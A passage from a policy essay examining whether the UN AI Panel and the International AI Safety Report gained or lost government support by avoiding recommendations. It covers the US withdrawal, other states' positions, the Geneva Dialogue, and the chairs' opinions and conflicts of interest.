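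Developers' own thresholds are more specific, and some already mark the point at which work must stop. An assessment could report that a model had reached the level at which its developer had promised to halt, which would be highly relevant to policy and purely descriptive. These thresholds are much less suitable as a general standard, because companies choose them, profit from the models they apply to and can rewrite them, as several did in 2025. Assessors who treated such a threshold as the goal would be letting a company decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

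Printing several tolerances side by side, as in the example of the training run, avoids adopting anyone's limit. The authors would still choose which ones to print, and readers might assume that the middle one was the sensible choice. Using limits that a government, regulator or company has actually proposed, and saying whose they are, would make the selection less arbitrary. The method's bigger weakness is that it needs probabilities. For many AI risks, experts can do little more than guess, and exact limits could make their guesses look more reliable than they are. If the estimates ran from nearly zero to 50%, the authors could honestly conclude only that most governments could not decide from the evidence whether to stop.

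For catastrophic risks, this still seems the fairest substitute, as long as authors explain how weak the estimates are. Existing law is a better starting point when the risk is discrimination or another harm that governments have already decided to prevent.

Governments could also specify the conditions for a report to analyse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Member States could ask it what developers would have to do to stay within each of two or three different limits, without first agreeing on a limit.

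## Has neutrality kept governments behind AI assessments?

Ressa told journalists in July 2026 that the UN AI Panel's report was usable in Washington because it did not prescribe policy. By then the US government had voted against appointing the Panel and had declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. China and the European Union supported both the Panel's appointment and the Safety Report.

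### How the United States withdrew its support

The US Department of Commerce appeared by name in the first full edition of the Safety Report, in January 2025. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version, published in February 2026. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the second edition.

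Both editions avoided recommendations, so the rule cannot explain why the United States supported the first but not the second. Experts did most of the work on the first edition under Joe Biden and started the second under Donald Trump. In January 2026 Trump's government left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, and its refusal to sign the report may have been part of the same retreat from international cooperation. Officials may also have disliked something in the text. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision.

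The refusal made little practical difference, because a government's backing never meant that it had approved the text.

The United States at first let the UN AI Panel go ahead. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, through a resolution that already called for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). American diplomats could have asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States cast the only vote against another resolution at the same meeting, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

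On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly was asked to vote on the list of the Artificial Intelligence Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

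Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, explained the American vote by calling the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. The United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

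Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, went further at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later that month. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that policies focused on "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

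### What Washington objected to

None of these complaints was about a recommendation. The Panel could not have made one by 12 February, because it had no members yet. Lovelace's remark about regulation comes closest, and the rule does address it, since the Panel may not even recommend regulation. But her complaints about the UN's competence, authoritarian influence and the choice of members would apply equally to a panel that published only statistics.

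Kratsios's complaint about fear is about what international bodies choose to discuss. An assessment can avoid recommendations and still devote most of its pages to what could go wrong. The Safety Report does this by design, because it focuses on identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UN AI Panel has a wider mandate that includes the opportunities of AI. Washington should have preferred the Panel, or at least waited to see what it wrote, if the focus on risk had been its main objection.

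The UN's role doesn't explain everything either, because the Safety Report is not a UN document. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. In both assessments, foreign experts and governments help to describe the risks of a technology in which American companies lead.

The Trump administration has acted on those risks itself. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The same month, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the order in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*,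 a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. These policies suggest that the administration thinks AI risks are real but wants to judge them itself.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's declaration, although it had not joined the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris. It signed this political declaration in the same month that it voted against a panel whose mandate ruled out prescribing policy. So the rule against recommendations does not seem to decide whether the United States takes part.

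The rule may still have helped in August 2025, when a mandate to recommend regulation would have given American diplomats a strong reason to demand a vote. But there is no direct evidence that the wording persuaded them not to, and they opposed the Panel six months later even though the wording was the same.

Two Americans sit on the Panel despite their government's vote: Vipin Kumar, who studies data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. They serve in a personal capacity and don't need the government's support to stay. The Safety Report is also used in the United States, where California's law on reporting AI incidents draws on it, according to Tanner and colleagues.

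### What other governments wanted

At the February meeting, several other governments described their hopes for the Panel or their concerns about it. The table is based on the United Nations summary of their statements. The Group of 77 is a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, and "capacity-building" means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

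| Speaker | Main point |
|---|---|
| Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China | Developing countries should have a fair part in shaping AI governance |
| China | The Panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue" |
| Iran | Developing countries need a voice and impartial scientific guidance |
| Cyprus, for the EU and 15 other countries | The Panel's legitimacy depends on scientific excellence and independence |
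| United Kingdom | The Panel should publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement |
| Ukraine | The Russian member may have a conflict of interest |

None of them mentioned recommendations, though they had less reason to because the resolution had already settled that question. But their statements suggest that governments judge an assessment at least as much by who writes it, how it is written and whether it covers their own problems as by whether it makes recommendations.

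Supporters of the Panel also disagreed about what independence required. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries in the negotiations that set up the Panel wanted governments to have some way of guiding it and a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The final resolution gave governments no power over the text and asked only for "due consideration" of their nominees. Many developing countries voted for the Panel even though they did not get all the control they wanted.

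Governments still seemed pleased with the Panel in June, when its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Uruguay's representative welcomed "such an impartial panel". Ressa told the same meeting that a negotiator for the developing countries had asked whether science could stay independent of both politics and the AI industry. A ban on recommendations addresses only part of that question, because a company could influence which findings the Panel reports without asking it to recommend anything.

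China has supported both assessments while building an organisation of its own. It backed the Safety Report, which the state-owned newspaper China Daily described as making no specific policy recommendations. At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole) appear in Chinese AI law. This would be strong evidence that China finds the report useful, but the speakers are anonymous. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. Participants in the meeting noted that no Western countries had joined.

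India has also been friendly to both bodies. Its technology minister wrote a foreword to the Safety Report, and its AI summit hosted a session on the new UN Panel. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) reports that Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist on the Panel, complained at the session that evidence about AI's social effects was "coming to us from the west" and asked what was happening in India. If researchers have studied chatbots mainly in rich countries, a report on their findings will be less useful to Indian officials, however carefully it avoids favouring a policy.

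At the same session, France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, gave an example of how a forecast can matter to a government. Ministers may want to consider a universal basic income if AI is going to eliminate jobs, she said, but should think about retraining if it is going to change them. An assessment that improved the forecast would help them choose without recommending either policy.

Some governments find the rule convenient when they present a report to the public. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) promotes the report of the same name and points out that it makes no specific recommendations. The department can therefore publicise the findings without seeming to announce a new policy. This benefit is modest, but it is closer to what defenders of the rule have in mind than anything in the American debate.

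### What the Geneva Dialogue did with the findings

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, an article from CADE, a civil society project. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

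The programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), set aside one hour for the Panel to present its report. Delegates then discussed four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

The Geneva Dialogue was never likely to produce the prescriptions Ressa expected, because under the resolution the two diplomats who chair each Dialogue only write a summary of it, which governments do not have to agree on. Policymakers who wanted advice from the UN in July 2026 therefore got a report that avoided recommendations, followed by a summary of what people had said at the Dialogue. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

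It is hard to tell how much the Panel influenced that summary. Both documents say that developing countries need the ability to shape and govern AI, not just access to it. Delegates may have listened to the Panel, but governments had already put capacity-building first in consultations before the Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. They may just have noticed the findings that supported what they already wanted.

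Governments were the only group in those consultations to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first. An assessment that focuses on safety could therefore lose the interest of many governments even if it made no recommendations. The Panel may have moved the discussion slightly towards safety. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought that its report had extended the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Some also found the Geneva discussion abstract.

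Governments can reconsider their support in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the resolution allows the Assembly to review the Panel and the Dialogue and decide whether to continue them. By then the Panel should have published its first full annual report, and governments will have had time to find out whether they can use it.

### Bengio's own opinions

Bengio, who has a leading role in both assessments, has warned publicly since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Before the Safety Report came out in February 2026, he gave an interview for *Yoshua Bengio*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Speaking "not in his role as chair of the report but as an AI researcher", he said that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement, and compared this to the way they manage nuclear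 risks.

Critics could object that few readers will distinguish the two roles. In the same interview, while discussing the report, Bengio said that slow progress in managing AI risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The headline used a version of that remark, and the line below it described the report's findings. Anyone who read only those two lines could easily conclude that the report recommends government action.

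The co-chairs have also sounded like advocates when speaking for the Panel. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that the urgency of acting now could not be overstated. Ressa told delegates that "the window to act is open" and that the Panel was asking them to act. At the July press briefing, according to the United Nations transcript, Bengio described his role as "to raise a warning" and said that societies lacked the policies, regulation and international coordination to cope if AI continued to advance quickly.

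Ressa has even taken a side on the question that divides Washington from most other governments. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), she says that AI "needs to be a multilateral solution" and that the United Nations is the body that could provide it. An American official who thinks the UN is overreaching could quote her as proof. Critics of the IPCC used Rajendra Pachauri's remarks in a similar way when he chaired it.

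A chair's opinions might also affect the report itself. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden think the Panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They point out that these priorities match the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but object that the Panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

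Ressa's influence could be easier to see than Bengio's. One of the Panel's clearest prescriptions is the sentence about moving from content moderation to system architecture, and Ressa has spent much of her career studying how online platforms spread lies. But the UN chose members for their expertise, so one would expect their interests to match the report's priorities even if nobody had pushed a personal agenda.

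The Panel's working methods limit what any one member can do. Its members split into seven working groups, and everyone could attend the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. A smaller group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions, also in open meetings. Bengio has more power over the Safety Report, where he directs the writing, although more than 100 experts contributed.

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report says little about limits on AI that countries could agree on, and it discusses the drawbacks of international coordination. If Bengio had used the report to promote an international agreement, it would probably make a strong case for such limits. His influence could still show in how much space the report gives to extreme risks, but that is harder to judge because its commissioners asked for a report on risks.

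There is also little sign that either assessment lost American support because of his opinions. The United States backed the Safety Report's first edition when he was already its chair. It voted against the UN AI Panel almost three weeks before the members elected him co-chair, and neither Lovelace's reported objections nor Kratsios's speech mentioned him.

Choosing another chair might not have helped. Yann LeCun, who is as eminent as Bengio, has dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as "complete B.S.", so his appointment would have raised the same problem from the other side. A leading AI researcher with no public opinion on the subject would be hard to find. The chairs could agree to stay out of policy debates until their terms end, but Bengio thinks scientists have to take part in them, and governments would lose the advice of people who know the evidence well.

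An easier remedy would be to appoint two co-chairs who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The resolution already requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country, but it does not require a balance of opinion. Readers would then be less likely to mistake either co-chair's views for the Panel's. The two might take longer to agree on a text, which would be a drawback for a panel that has to report every year.

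### Checking for conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest usually means that someone stands to gain from a particular conclusion, which is different from having an opinion. Bengio may have both. Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* identifies him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. It may find it easier to raise money when governments worry about AI risks. This does not show that the connection has influenced him, but readers could reasonably want to know about it, as they would if a panel member held shares in an AI company.

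The resolution requires candidates for the UN AI Panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if they are appointed. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not name anyone to review them or specify what happens if a member has a conflict of interest.

The IPCC's system is stronger in that a standing committee reviews participants' disclosures, though these are also confidential, according to Tucker and colleagues. The European Medicines Agency goes further and publishes members' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations too, and to set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

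Ukraine's abstention shows why this would be useful. Its representative said that the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Panel has not published its members' interests, outsiders cannot tell what he disclosed or whether anyone at the UN thought it was a problem.

Funding and staffing raise similar questions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, support the Panel, but its report does not give the amounts or any conditions. The Panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The Safety Report faces a comparable difficulty because its secretariat is part of a British government institute. Tucker and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed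 the Panel.

Publishing the declarations would probably not persuade the Trump administration to support the Panel, given its wider objections to the UN. But publishing them with an account of how the UN chose the members would answer Lovelace's complaint about a "non-transparent" process, which the rule against recommendations does not address.
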